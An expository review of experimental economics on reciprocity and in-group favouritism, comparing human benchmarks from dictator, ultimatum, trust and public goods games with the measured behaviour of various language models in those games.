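# How language models respond to reciprocity and group identity in economic decisions

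## The games, the theory and how people behave

Reciprocity and group identity are two of the best-studied influences on how people divide money. Reciprocity means rewarding those who have been kind and punishing those who have not. Group identity affects decisions when people treat members of their own group differently from everybody else. Large language models respond to both when they make economic decisions. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) tested eight models in standard economic games. Most of the models made choices consistent with reciprocity, and the more capable ones showed group effects more often.

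Suppose a team leader asks a model to divide a $1,000 bonus between the leader and a colleague, and the model proposes an even split. The leader asks again with one added sentence, saying either that the colleague stayed late last year to rescue the leader's project or that the colleague spoke badly of the leader to management. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so if the proposed split shifts by more than the ordinary randomness of the model's output, the added sentence caused the change. The colleague is the counterpart, the party whose payoff the decision affects. The added sentence is a cue, information about the counterpart's past conduct or group that varies while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. "The colleague is from your own department" would also be a cue.

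The tools and benchmarks for studying such shifts come from experiments on people. Without the benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour is normal.

### Four games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. The second player makes no choices, so the first has no retaliation to fear and no earlier action to reciprocate. The amount the first player gives therefore reveals a distributional preference, which is how a player weighs their own payoff against another's, regardless of what the other has done.

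In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A responder who rejects a small but positive offer gives up money to punish the proposer, or perhaps to avoid ending up with less than the proposer. A proposer's generosity is weaker evidence of their motives because they may offer a decent share only to avoid rejection, as Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi (2019) point out in *Trust Games and Beyond*.

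In the trust game, a sender passes any part of an endowment to a receiver, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three. The receiver may then return any part of the multiplied amount, or none. Sending money suggests that the sender expects reciprocity, and returning money suggests that the receiver is reciprocating, though generosity can produce both.

In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Each dollar a member contributes returns less than a dollar to that member, so a selfish player gives nothing, even though everyone would do better if everyone gave. The game shows how willing players are to cooperate and, over repeated rounds, whether that depends on what the others do.

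In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) estimated how much of the money that receivers return in a trust game is reciprocity by comparing two groups of receivers. One group played the ordinary game. The other held equivalent amounts of money that nobody had chosen to send them, so they had no kindness to repay. According to Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, the first group returned $4.94 on average and the second gave $2.06. On those figures, receivers would have given about two fifths of the apparent repayment anyway. Cox also compared senders, who passed $5.97 when the receiver could reciprocate and $3.63 when the receiver could not. Drucker and colleagues repeated Cox's study in 2026 and reproduced one finding but not a second. Their result doesn't undermine the logic of Cox's method, but the dollar figures deserve some caution.

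Reciprocity can be direct or indirect. In direct reciprocity, the decider rewards or punishes a counterpart for how it treated them, as in the bonus case. In indirect reciprocity, the decider responds to how the counterpart treated someone else, so the response depends on reputation.

### A weight on the other's payoff

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put distributional preferences and reciprocity into one formula. Player B is deciding, and player A is the counterpart:

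U = w·πA + (1 − w)·πB, where w = ρr + σs + θq

U is B's utility. πA and πB are the money payoffs of A and B, and w is the weight B places on A's payoff. The letters r, s and q are switches:

- r is 1 when B comes out ahead of A, and 0 otherwise.
- s is 1 when B comes out behind A, and 0 otherwise.
- q is −1 when A has misbehaved, and 0 otherwise.

ρ (rho) is the weight B gives to someone poorer, σ (sigma) is the weight B gives to someone richer, and θ (theta) is the amount by which either weight falls if A has misbehaved. Here, "misbehaved" means that A has pursued self-interest at the expense of the players' joint welfare.

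Rival theories of fairness then predict different signs for ρ and σ. If both are positive, with ρ at least as large as σ, B wants everyone to do well and cares most about whoever has less. If ρ is positive and σ negative, B dislikes inequality itself and will pay to reduce the payoff of someone richer. If neither is positive, B is competitive. The formula has no term for repaying kindness, and Charness and Rabin found little evidence in their data that it needed one.

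A cue can change B's preferences without changing B's choice. Suppose B puts weight w on the other player's payoff and 1 − w on their own, whether B is ahead or behind. B can keep, which pays the other player 400 and B 800, or share, which pays the other player 800 and B 600. Keeping is worth 400w + 800(1 − w), or 800 − 400w, to B. Sharing is worth 800w + 600(1 − w), or 600 + 200w, so B shares when w exceeds one third. A cue that raises w from 0.25 to 0.40 therefore changes B's choice, but one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.20 does not, even though both raise w by 0.15.

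Real deciders are noisier than that. Charness and Rabin assumed that B picks an option with a probability that rises with its utility:

P(share) = e^(γU(share)) / (e^(γU(share)) + e^(γU(keep)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and γ (gamma) measures how sharply choices follow utility. At γ = 0, B is equally likely to choose either option, and at very large γ, B almost always chooses the one with higher utility. With their estimate of γ, 0.015, raising w from 0.25 to 0.40 increases the chance of sharing from 32% to 65%, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the chance from 7% to 23%. The size of a behavioural shift thus depends on how the options' utilities compare before the cue as well as on how much the cue changes w, so a cue with no visible effect in one game may have a large effect in another.

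The estimates came from 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, who made 1,697 decisions across 29 small games. With reciprocity in the model, ρ was 0.424 and σ was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People put substantial weight on a counterpart who had less than they did and next to none on one who had more. Misbehaviour cut the weight by about 0.11. (The published table prints θ as −0.111, which does not fit the formula's own sign convention. The text makes clear that Charness and Rabin read it as a reduction.)

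In one of Charness and Rabin's games, player B could give up 25 units so that player A would get 750 instead of 400. When A had no move, 48% of B players in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley did so. In another version, B faced the same choice after A had turned down an even split of 550 each, and the shares fell to 7% and 18%. They call this "concern withdrawal", which is milder than revenge because B only stops making sacrifices for A.

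Kindness had a much smaller effect. Across the games in which B could pay to help, B did so 44% of the time when A had made no move, 36% after A had helped B and 11% after A had hurt B. These figures come from different mixes of games, and the 11% rests on only 66 decisions, but they give no sign that people repay a favour with extra generosity. Kindness may do more to prevent spite than to prompt sacrifice. In one game, B could hold A down to 400 instead of 750 at no cost or gain to B, and 31% did so when A had made no move. Only 6% did so after A had given up a sure 750 to let B earn anything at all.

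Punishment also became much more common when it was free. In two three-player games, A could accept 800 for everyone or pass the decision to C, who would then receive 400 regardless. C could only choose whether A or an innocent third player got 1,200, leaving the other with almost nothing. C gave the low payoff to A in 30 of 36 cases. This is a costless allocation, in which the decider divides points between two others and can keep none of them. In a costly allocation, the decider gives up a point for every point given to someone else.

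### Groups made from nothing

In 1971, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues ran the first minimal-group experiments to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own side. A minimal group is defined only by an arbitrary label, not by history or shared interest. Tajfel's labels were based on whether people preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In the standard experiment, anonymous members who never meet or talk divide money or points between other people and can't keep any themselves. They still tend to give more to the in-group (those who share their label) than to the out-group (those who do not), and the difference between the two amounts is called favouritism.

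Real groups such as ethnic communities or clans differ in many ways besides the label. Goette, Huffman and Meier note that random assignment to minimal groups lets researchers draw conclusions about what membership itself causes. A weakness of the method is that Tajfel's deciders had no money of their own at stake. Some later experiments in which they did found no favouritism between minimal groups.

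Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, set out to measure what happens when favouritism has a price. They extended the Charness and Rabin formula so that group membership could change both distributional weights:

w = ρ(1 + aI)r + σ(1 + bI)s

The indicator I is 1 when A and B belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. For an in-group counterpart, a is the proportional change in ρ and b is the proportional change in σ. The equation omits the misbehaviour term because Chen and Li estimated reciprocity separately.

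Their experiment ran in 36 sessions at the University of Michigan, and the analysis included 562 participants. In the main version, participants joined a Klee group or a Kandinsky group based on which paintings they chose. They chatted online with their own group to identify two more paintings, then divided tokens between pairs of other participants. Finally, they played some of 24 two-person games for real money, stating for each game what they would do with an in-group counterpart and with an out-group one. Control participants played the games without any groups.

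In the costless stage, Chen and Li reproduced Tajfel's result. When participants divided tokens between an in-group member and an out-group member, they gave the in-group member more, and the difference was 32% to 38% of the total. When both recipients came from the same group, participants split the tokens almost evenly. The weights in the costly games were as follows:

| Weight on the counterpart's payoff | No groups | In-group | Out-group |
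|---|---|---|---|
| Decider ahead (ρ, "charity") | 0.427 | 0.474 | 0.323 |
| Decider behind (σ, "envy" when negative) | −0.049 | −0.008 | −0.112 |

Charity is 47% higher towards the in-group than towards the out-group, and envy is 93% lower, though that is a drop from a small number to almost zero. The comparison with the control sessions seems more informative, because it shows that the group label mostly made people treat outsiders worse. Charity towards the in-group is only 0.047 above the level without groups, while charity towards the out-group is 0.104 below it. Out-group pairs also earned less than pairs in the control sessions, and in-group pairs did not earn significantly more.

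These weights also apply to the choice between keeping (400, 800) and sharing (800, 600). Sharing leaves the decider with less than the counterpart, so both weights enter the condition for sharing, which becomes 2ρ + σ > 1. The left side is 0.94 for an in-group counterpart and 0.53 for an out-group one. A consistent decider would therefore keep the money in both cases. A noisy decider, with Charness and Rabin's γ, would share about 45% of the time with the in-group and 20% with the out-group.

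Group membership also changed reciprocity. Participants were 18.6 percentage points more likely to reward an in-group counterpart for a kind move, and 12.8 points less likely to punish one for an unkind move. Making punishment 100 tokens (one dollar) more expensive cut it by 32 points, so a shared taste in paintings reduced punishment about as much as a 40-cent increase in its price. This leniency may not be general, since Chen and Li cite a bargaining experiment by McLeish and Oxoby in which people punished unfair offers from their own group more harshly.

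Tajfel argued that sorting people into categories, even by a meaningless label, is enough to make them favour their own group. The rival explanation is that people favour their own group because they expect favours in return, which would make favouritism a form of reciprocity. Yamagishi and Kiyonari supported this explanation with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Players favoured their in-group when both moved at once, but not when they moved first and believed that the other player would see their choice and could respond to it directly.

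The results of Chen and Li's variations somewhat favour Tajfel's account. Assigning people to groups by having them draw a coloured slip from a stack of envelopes worked as well as grouping them by a real preference for Klee. Removing the group chat changed behaviour significantly in one of 24 games, though people who had chatted felt more attached to their group. When participants went straight from labels to games, 56% treated the groups differently, compared with 39% in the full version. That difference is only weakly significant, but it counts against the idea that mutual help drives the effect. Chen and Li suspect that the label's effect fades with time, or that some people are satisfied once they have had a chance to favour their own group at no cost to themselves.

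Even at 56%, a large minority ignored the labels. *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences* (Kranton and Sanders, 2017) argues that individual tendencies may explain group bias better than the history or nature of the division between groups. Favouritism can be moderate on average even when some people discriminate heavily and others never do.

### How large the effects are across studies

In pooled results from many cooperation experiments, people cooperate more with in-group than with out-group members by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32), which researchers class as a small to medium effect. If cooperation followed a bell curve, roughly 63% of people facing an in-group member would cooperate more than the average person facing an out-group member. The effect is considerably weaker than the costless splits in Michigan would suggest.

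Trust-game returns are harder to reduce to one number. With tripled transfers, a receiver has to send back a third of the money for the sender to break even. Cox's receivers returned about 28% of what they received, so the average sender lost a dollar by trusting. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin gathered 84 replications from 29 countries and found that the standard deviation of average returns across studies was about a quarter of the mean. Differences in experimental procedure accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in returns and 40% of the variation in amounts sent. Receivers also returned less in countries with more ethnic division or more income inequality. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, later pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Returns varied with the experimenter's multiplier, and the amount sent depended on whether the counterpart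 was simulated. Anyone who compares a model's returns with "the human level" therefore has to specify the human sample and the experimental procedure.

When the same people play together repeatedly, the rate at which a partner has actually reciprocated is by far the strongest influence on how they learn to trust, according to *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants.

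## How the effect of a cue is isolated and measured

Like the bonus example, experiments on cues in language models use two prompts that differ only in the cue. A researcher collects many answers to each prompt, because the same prompt can produce a $500 offer one time and a $450 offer the next. The researcher then averages the answers to each prompt and subtracts one average from the other.

If a model gives $60 more to a colleague from its own department than to one from another department, it may be generous to the first or stingy to the second. Finding out which requires a third prompt that doesn't mention departments. Chen and Li's experiment on people included control sessions without groups for the same purpose.

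### Two options and four motives

Leng and Yuan built their main tests on a two-option dictator game. The model plays person B and picks option B1 or B2. Each option sets one payoff for B and one for person A. Each of the four payoffs is 0, 200, 400 or 600, which makes 256 combinations, or 240 after removing those in which the two options are identical. They ran each combination five times per model, for 1,200 runs, and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a low 0.2.

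To find out what drove the choices, they fitted a regression:

a = β₀ + βI·(self-interest) + βC·(competition) + βD·(difference aversion) + βW·(social welfare) + ε

Here a is +1 if the model chose B1, −1 if it chose B2 and 0 if it chose neither. β₀ picks up any general lean towards B1, and ε is noise. Each motive is +1 when it favours B1, −1 when it favours B2 and 0 when it favours neither:

- Self-interest favours the option that pays B more.
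- Competition favours the option that leaves B further ahead of A, or less far behind.
- Difference aversion favours the option with the smaller gap, whoever is ahead.
- Social welfare favours the option with the larger total.

In the earlier choice between keeping (400 for A, 800 for B) and sharing (800 for A, 600 for B), let keeping be B1. Self-interest and competition both favor keeping, so they are coded +1. Difference aversion is coded −1 because sharing cuts the gap from 400 to 200, and social welfare is coded −1 because sharing raises the total from 1,200 to 1,400. A model that keeps the money here could be selfish or competitive. The regression can separate these two motives only because they favor different options in other payoff combinations.

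A coefficient of 0.3 means that when a motive switches from favouring B2 to favouring B1, and the other motives stay the same, the chance of choosing B1 rises by 30 percentage points. A decider that always chose the larger payoff for itself would have a βI of 1 and coefficients of 0 for the other motives.

For the group tests, Leng and Yuan added a sentence placing person A in the model's own group or the other group. They created the groups in four ways:

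- The model "drew" a maize or blue slip from a stack of envelopes.
- It "preferred" paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky.
- The two players came from the same hometown or from different ones.
- They came from the same school or from different ones.

The groups based on slips and paintings are minimal groups borrowed from Chen and Li, while those based on hometowns and schools are closer to real ties. The researchers assign an outcome at random and write it into the prompt, rather than having the model draw a slip or look at paintings. Each model made 9,600 decisions, covering every combination of 240 payoff combinations, four kinds of group and two possible relationships five times.

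The regression then gains four interaction terms, where G is 1 if the players share a group and 0 otherwise:

γI·G·(self-interest) + γC·G·(competition) + γD·G·(difference aversion) + γW·G·(social welfare)

The coefficient on social welfare (the total payoff) is βW for an out-group counterpart and βW + γW for an in-group one. If βW were 0.3 and γW were 0.2 (invented figures), the coefficient would be 0.3 for an out-group counterpart and 0.5 for an in-group one. G does not appear on its own because B1 and B2 are arbitrary names, and sharing a group is no reason to prefer either.

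Reciprocity needs only a subtraction:

reciprocity = P(generous choice after a kind act) − P(generous choice after an unkind act)

In the direct version, player A has already made a choice affecting the model's own payoff. In the indirect version, the model plays a third person, C, who learns how A treated B and then makes a choice affecting A. The generous choice in both versions is the option that pays A more. Leng and Yuan kept only the 120 payoff combinations in which helping the other player never pays the helper more, so self-interest alone could not explain kindness. If a model were generous 70% of the time after kind acts and 45% after unkind ones (invented figures), its reciprocity would be the difference, 0.25.

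That figure could reflect reward, punishment or both, because the formula has no neutral case. The distinction matters because Charness and Rabin's participants reacted much more strongly to harm than to help. In the printed prompts, the second round also offers the same payoffs as the first with the roles swapped, but the option numbers do not change. If A was kind by choosing option 1, the generous reply is also option 1, so a model that only repeated A's number would get a perfect reciprocity score of 1. Swapping the numbers in half of the prompts would distinguish copying from reciprocity.

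### Separating a label from a history

Leng and Yuan's sentence about group membership mentions no past dealings, but real colleagues who share a group have usually dealt with each other before. Yujiao Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) uses matched conditions to measure the effects of group membership and past dealings separately.

Her experiments take place in small "societies", typically of eight copies of a model. The copies, or agents, have anonymous names such as A1 and A2, and belong to two groups with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The results go into a log for each agent, which by the end lists about thirty events with everybody's group attached. This log is the history. Each agent then makes a series of one-off decisions, with no memory of the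 previous ones, under conditions that include these:

| Condition | History in the prompt | Candidates for the points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Two peers, labels hidden |
| Label only | None | The same peers, labels shown |
| History and label | Full log | The same peers, labels shown |
| History only | Full log | The same peers, labels hidden |
| Strangers | Full log | Two newcomers, labels shown |
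| Aliases | Full log | The same peers under new names |

Comparing favouritism across these conditions gives the two main measures:

label effect = favouritism (label only) − favouritism (neither)

history effect = favouritism (history and label) − favouritism (label only)

Chen calls the label effect the "cue effect". As an invented example, suppose favouritism is 0 with neither label nor history, 2 with the label alone and 6 with both. The label effect is then 2 and the history effect is 4. Someone who compared only the first and third conditions would get 6 and attribute all of it to "group identity".

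The last two conditions test whether favouritism depends on recognising individuals. An agent whose log lists A7 as Blue still knows A7's group when the labels are hidden. Giving the agents new names breaks that link, so any favouritism that disappears under aliases depended on recognition. In the strangers condition, the agent has never dealt with the newcomers and can respond only to their labels.

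Chen ran the core tests as both costless and costly allocations. In the costless version, the agent splits all ten points between the candidates. In the costly version, it can also keep points, which makes favouritism harder to interpret. For example, an agent without a history might keep 6 points and give 3 to the in-group and 1 to the out-group, while an agent with a history might keep none and give 7.5 and 2.5. Favouritism, measured as the difference between the two amounts given, rises from 2 to 5, but both agents give the in-group three quarters of what they give away. Most of Chen's models kept less once they had a history, so the in-group's share of the points given is worth checking alongside the difference.

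The agents also produce their own history in the first ten rounds, so two models that show different history effects may have been reacting to different events. To hold the history constant, Chen replaced the live log in some experiments with one she had scripted, in which, for example, each group favours itself or everyone splits evenly.

### Thirteen columns

Many minimal-group experiments do not let the decider name an amount. Tajfel and his colleagues gave participants matrices instead, and each participant picked one column, which set the payoffs of two other people. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, works through a well-known version with 13 columns. Five of them are enough to show the pattern:

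| Column | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Second recipient | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

The middle column gives both people 13 points, so choosing it looks fair. Suppose the second recipient is the in-group member. Columns further to the right give that person more points and a bigger lead, but they also raise the total, so someone who didn't care about groups might choose them too. Researchers therefore present the matrix again with the in-group member in the first row. Column 13 still offers that person the most points, but only column 1 offers the largest lead, 7 against 1. Choosing column 1 over the middle column gives the in-group member 6 fewer points but puts them 6 ahead.

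The "pull score" is the difference between a participant's choices in the two versions. Blank's hypothetical participant goes 10 of a possible 12 steps towards the high-total end when that also puts the in-group ahead, but only 3 steps when it puts them behind. The score is 7, which measures the pull of wanting to beat the other group. A participant who ignored the groups would score 0.

An average near the middle is weak evidence of fairness, because random choices also average near the middle and opposing strategies can cancel out. In Blank's experiment with 32 people, the mean pull towards an in-group lead was 0.67, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but seeking that lead was the dominant strategy for seven of them.

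*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for 64 agents. In its matrices, a gain for one recipient generally means a loss for the other. One matrix runs from 18 and 6 in the first column, through 12 each in the middle, to 7 and 18 in the last. The in-group recipient is in the first row, so an average choice below column 7 suggests favouritism. To rule out a preference for low-numbered columns, the researchers had agents choose between two members of the same group, and in one check they swapped the rows.

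Column numbers from different matrices are not on the same scale. In the matrix just described, each step to the left usually gives the in-group 1 more point and the out-group 1 fewer. In another matrix, each step usually gives the in-group 4 more points and the out-group 2 fewer, so the gap between them widens three times as fast. The middle column of that second matrix gives each recipient −2 points, while the first column gives the in-group 19 and the out-group −14, which raises the total from −4 to 5. An agent might leave the middle just to raise the total, though that would not explain why it moved left rather than right.

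### Limits of the measures

The payoffs in all these experiments are nominal. Researchers cannot really pay a model, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, so they can only describe a payment in the prompt. The cost of a "costly" allocation is also only described. Leng and Yuan varied the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000 and saw little change in the models' preferences. That could mean the preferences are stable, or that changing the stakes had little effect because they were hypothetical.

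Repeated runs of one model are not independent subjects. In the dictator game run by Wang, Yao and their colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 runs. The same result from 100 people would be good evidence about people in general, but these runs are evidence only of how one model answers one prompt. Another thousand runs would not show what GPT-4o does when the wording changes. Chen partly allows for this by reducing each society of agents to a single number, because agents with a shared history are not independent. Most of her comparisons therefore rest on four to eight societies per model, however many answers the agents gave.

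Low variation also inflates standardised effect sizes such as d, which divide a difference by the spread of the answers. If a model's offers from a $1,000 bonus have a standard deviation of $10, a $20 shift gives a d of 2. That effect size would be very large in a study of people, but the shift is only 2% of the bonus.

The answer format can also affect the results. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared open-ended and multiple-choice answers from four models in five decisions and found significant differences in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Leng and Yuan's two options, Chen's free division of points and the 13-column matrices may therefore produce different results for the same model.

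A binary choice can hide a change in the weight on the counterpart's payoff, as the keep-or-share example showed. Leng and Yuan's coding discards more information because it records only the direction of each motive. Giving up 200 points to raise A's payoff from 0 to 400 is coded the same as giving up 200 to raise it from 0 to 600. Their coefficients therefore measure how reliably a motive predicts the choice, not the weights in Charness and Rabin's formula.

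Scales with a maximum can also hide the size of an effect. If a label alone produces favouritism of 9 out of 10, the history effect cannot exceed 1, however strongly the model would respond to history on a longer scale. Chen attributes the small history effects in her costless task to this ceiling. The matrices have the same problem, since an agent that already chooses column 1 cannot choose a more extreme column.

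## Responses to kind and unkind acts

Most of the models tested treat a counterpart better after a kind act than after an unkind one. Leng and Yuan found direct reciprocity in seven of their eight models from 2023 and 2024. The exception was Mistral 7B, one of the smallest, whose choices did not differ significantly between the two cases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reciprocated most strongly. Meta's LLaMA models and Mixtral, a larger model from Mistral, were up to 20 percentage points more likely to choose generously after a kind act. Some of this effect could come from the models copying the counterpart's option number.

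Leng and Yuan's score does not separate reward from punishment, but the first version of their paper, from December 2023, suggests that GPT-4 rewarded kindness less readily than people typically do and retaliated strongly when a counterpart had harmed it. How unusual its response to kindness is depends on the comparison group, because Charness and Rabin's participants showed no extra generosity after a favour.

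The later version looks for the same distinction in the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. A separate model, GPT-4o, labelled each sentence with the value it expressed. Leng and Yuan then compared runs of the same prompt in which the reasoning did and did not mention a given value. In every model except GPT-4, mentioning positive reciprocity (repaying kindness) raised the chance of a generous choice by 16 to 42 percentage points. Mentioning negative reciprocity (repaying harm) lowered that chance only in GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B, by 17 to 20 points. The written reasons may not drive the choices, but GPT-4's pattern matches the earlier finding.

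### Rewarding kindness

The trust game tests positive reciprocity. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, ran it on ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. They used the public chat pages between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe older models than the publication date suggests. Sender and receiver each started with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The receiver got three times the amount sent and could return any number of the points it then held. The study collected 600 to 700 one-shot games from each chatbot. The human comparison data came from an earlier experiment with 82 women.

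People and chatbots both sent about half of their points, but the chatbots returned more. On average, people gave back 17% of what they held, Claude about 23%, Bard about 27% and ChatGPT-4 about 32%. If a sender passed 8 points, the receiver would hold 36. At those rates, a person would return about 6, leaving the sender 2 points worse off. Claude would return about 8, and ChatGPT-4 between 11 and 12.

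Larger returns need not mean stronger reciprocity, since Cox's experiment showed that human receivers would have given some of the money anyway. A better sign is whether players give more when their partner has just given more, which Ou and colleagues tested in six-round games. When a receiver's return rose by 10 percentage points, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 percentage points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard did not significantly adjust their transfers as senders, and Claude sent about 2 percentage points less. When a sender's transfer rose by 10 percentage points, human receivers returned about 3 percentage points more, Claude 1 more and Bard 0.3 more.

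These small responses were also unstable. Bard's response as a receiver turned negative in a variant where the roll of a die could end the game early. One weakness of the design is that each chatbot played both sides, with five six-round games per request. It was therefore responding to its own output, which may be a poor substitute for a separate player.

Instructions changed the chatbots' behaviour far more than their partners' moves did. In the one-shot game, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% when told to play selfishly and about 50% when told to play unselfishly. Human participants who had given little in a separate dictator game returned 18%, and those who had given more returned 20%.

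More recent work shows a much clearer response to a partner's record. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained towards prosocial or antisocial conduct. With no record of the other player, the prosocial models sent more in a trust game. One model, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. After ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, even the antisocial models sent $7.30, compared with about $8.60 for the prosocial ones.

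After three exchanges in which the other player had exploited them, both the prosocial and the antisocial models sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30. This is surprising, because a longer record of mistreatment would normally be a reason to send less. A test that uses only one record length may therefore misrepresent how a model responds to unkindness.

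A sender who passes more money to a partner with a good record may be rewarding the partner, or may simply expect to get more back. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) offers some support for the role of expectations. The researchers estimated how trustworthy 20 models expect a player to be before seeing much evidence, then showed models a single past interaction and asked for a decision. A Bayesian calculation, which updates the prior expectation using that interaction, predicted GPT-4.1's reciprocity well. This is consistent with a model that treats past kindness as evidence about a person, though a model that also wanted to repay kindness could behave in much the same way.

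### Punishing unkindness

The ultimatum game tests whether a responder will give up money to punish a low offer. People often reject offers below 20% of the total. Wang, Yao and colleagues asked four models for the smallest part of $100 they would accept, and collected 100 answers from each. GPT-4o answered $1 every time, close to what a purely selfish responder would accept. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also settled for less than people do, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

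The models' minimums depended heavily on the prompt. Assigning a persona, such as an occupation or an age, significantly changed the minimum in 52% of comparisons, compared with 12.5% for contributions in the public goods game. *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, by Araujo and Uhlig, found that choices in the ultimatum game can also vary with the stakes and with whether the opponent is a human or an AI. Wang, Yao and colleagues asked for the minimum before anyone had made an offer, so the models were setting a general policy for low offers and might respond differently to a particular person who had just made one.

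Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested punishment more broadly and compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. They ran each model 100 times in each of six games, three measuring cooperation and three measuring willingness to pay to punish. The punishment games were the ultimatum game, second-party punishment and third-party punishment. In second-party punishment, the model can punish a player who failed to cooperate with it. In third-party punishment, it can punish a player who failed to cooperate with someone else.

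Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four model families, by very different amounts. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in only 16. With reasoning, cooperation by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96 to 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 100 to 96 when Li and Shirado turned on its extended thinking. DeepSeek's drop was small because V3 cooperated in only 3 runs even without reasoning, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, cooperated in none.

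The effect on punishment was less consistent. In this table, a higher minimum means more punishment, because the responder rejects more offers:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Minimum share accepted (ultimatum) | Punished a player who wronged the model | Punished a player who wronged someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10% → 7% | 13 → 4 of 100 | 98 → 59 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9% → 8% | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
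| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10% → 22% | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |

Claude followed DeepSeek's pattern, with less second-party punishment and more punishment in the other two games. Reasoning models were weaker at enforcing norms across all three games only in the OpenAI and Google pairs, although the paper's abstract describes them as consistently weaker. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 in the ultimatum game is only weakly significant. GPT-4o's average minimum acceptable offer of 10% also differs from the $1 out of $100 that Wang, Yao and colleagues recorded, which is another sign that the answer depends heavily on the prompt.

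The OpenAI result suggests that a model that responds weakly to unkindness is not necessarily being lenient. Punishing costs the punisher money in these games, just as cooperating does, so a model that works out which option pays it most has a reason to avoid both. Li and Shirado interpret o1's behaviour this way. If they are right, negative reciprocity should weaken when it is expensive and persist when it is free or profitable. However, DeepSeek-R1 does not fit this account, because it gave less than DeepSeek-V3 in the dictator game yet demanded a larger share as an ultimatum responder.

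Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason for longer. In a one-shot public goods game, it contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one run they ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The content of the steps may therefore explain at least some of the drop, and different steps might have led GPT-4o towards the group's interest.

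### Repeated games

Retaliation can be profitable when the same players meet again. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

One of GPT-4's partners was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round. Continuing to defect was also more profitable than forgiving the program, because it earned 90 points and going straight back to cooperation would have earned 72.

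Self-interest does not fully explain GPT-4's choices. Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although constant defection would have earned 100. After a single unkind act, however, it exploited a partner it had been willing to cooperate with. This pattern largely held when Akata and colleagues changed the option labels, the order of the options, the cover story and the length of the game. When they told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start.

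Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, provides evidence on much newer models. He tested 25 of them in 38 games, most of them repeated. For the cooperation games, he calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated in the previous round and how often it did so after the opponent had defected. The difference between the two rates, in the last column here, resembles Leng and Yuan's reciprocity score:

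| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

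Recent models range from very strong reciprocity to almost none, and LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more with opponents that had just defected. Newer models are not consistently more or less reciprocal than older ones. The two small GPT-5 models defected almost regardless of what the opponent did, but they may not represent OpenAI's larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of decisions, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.

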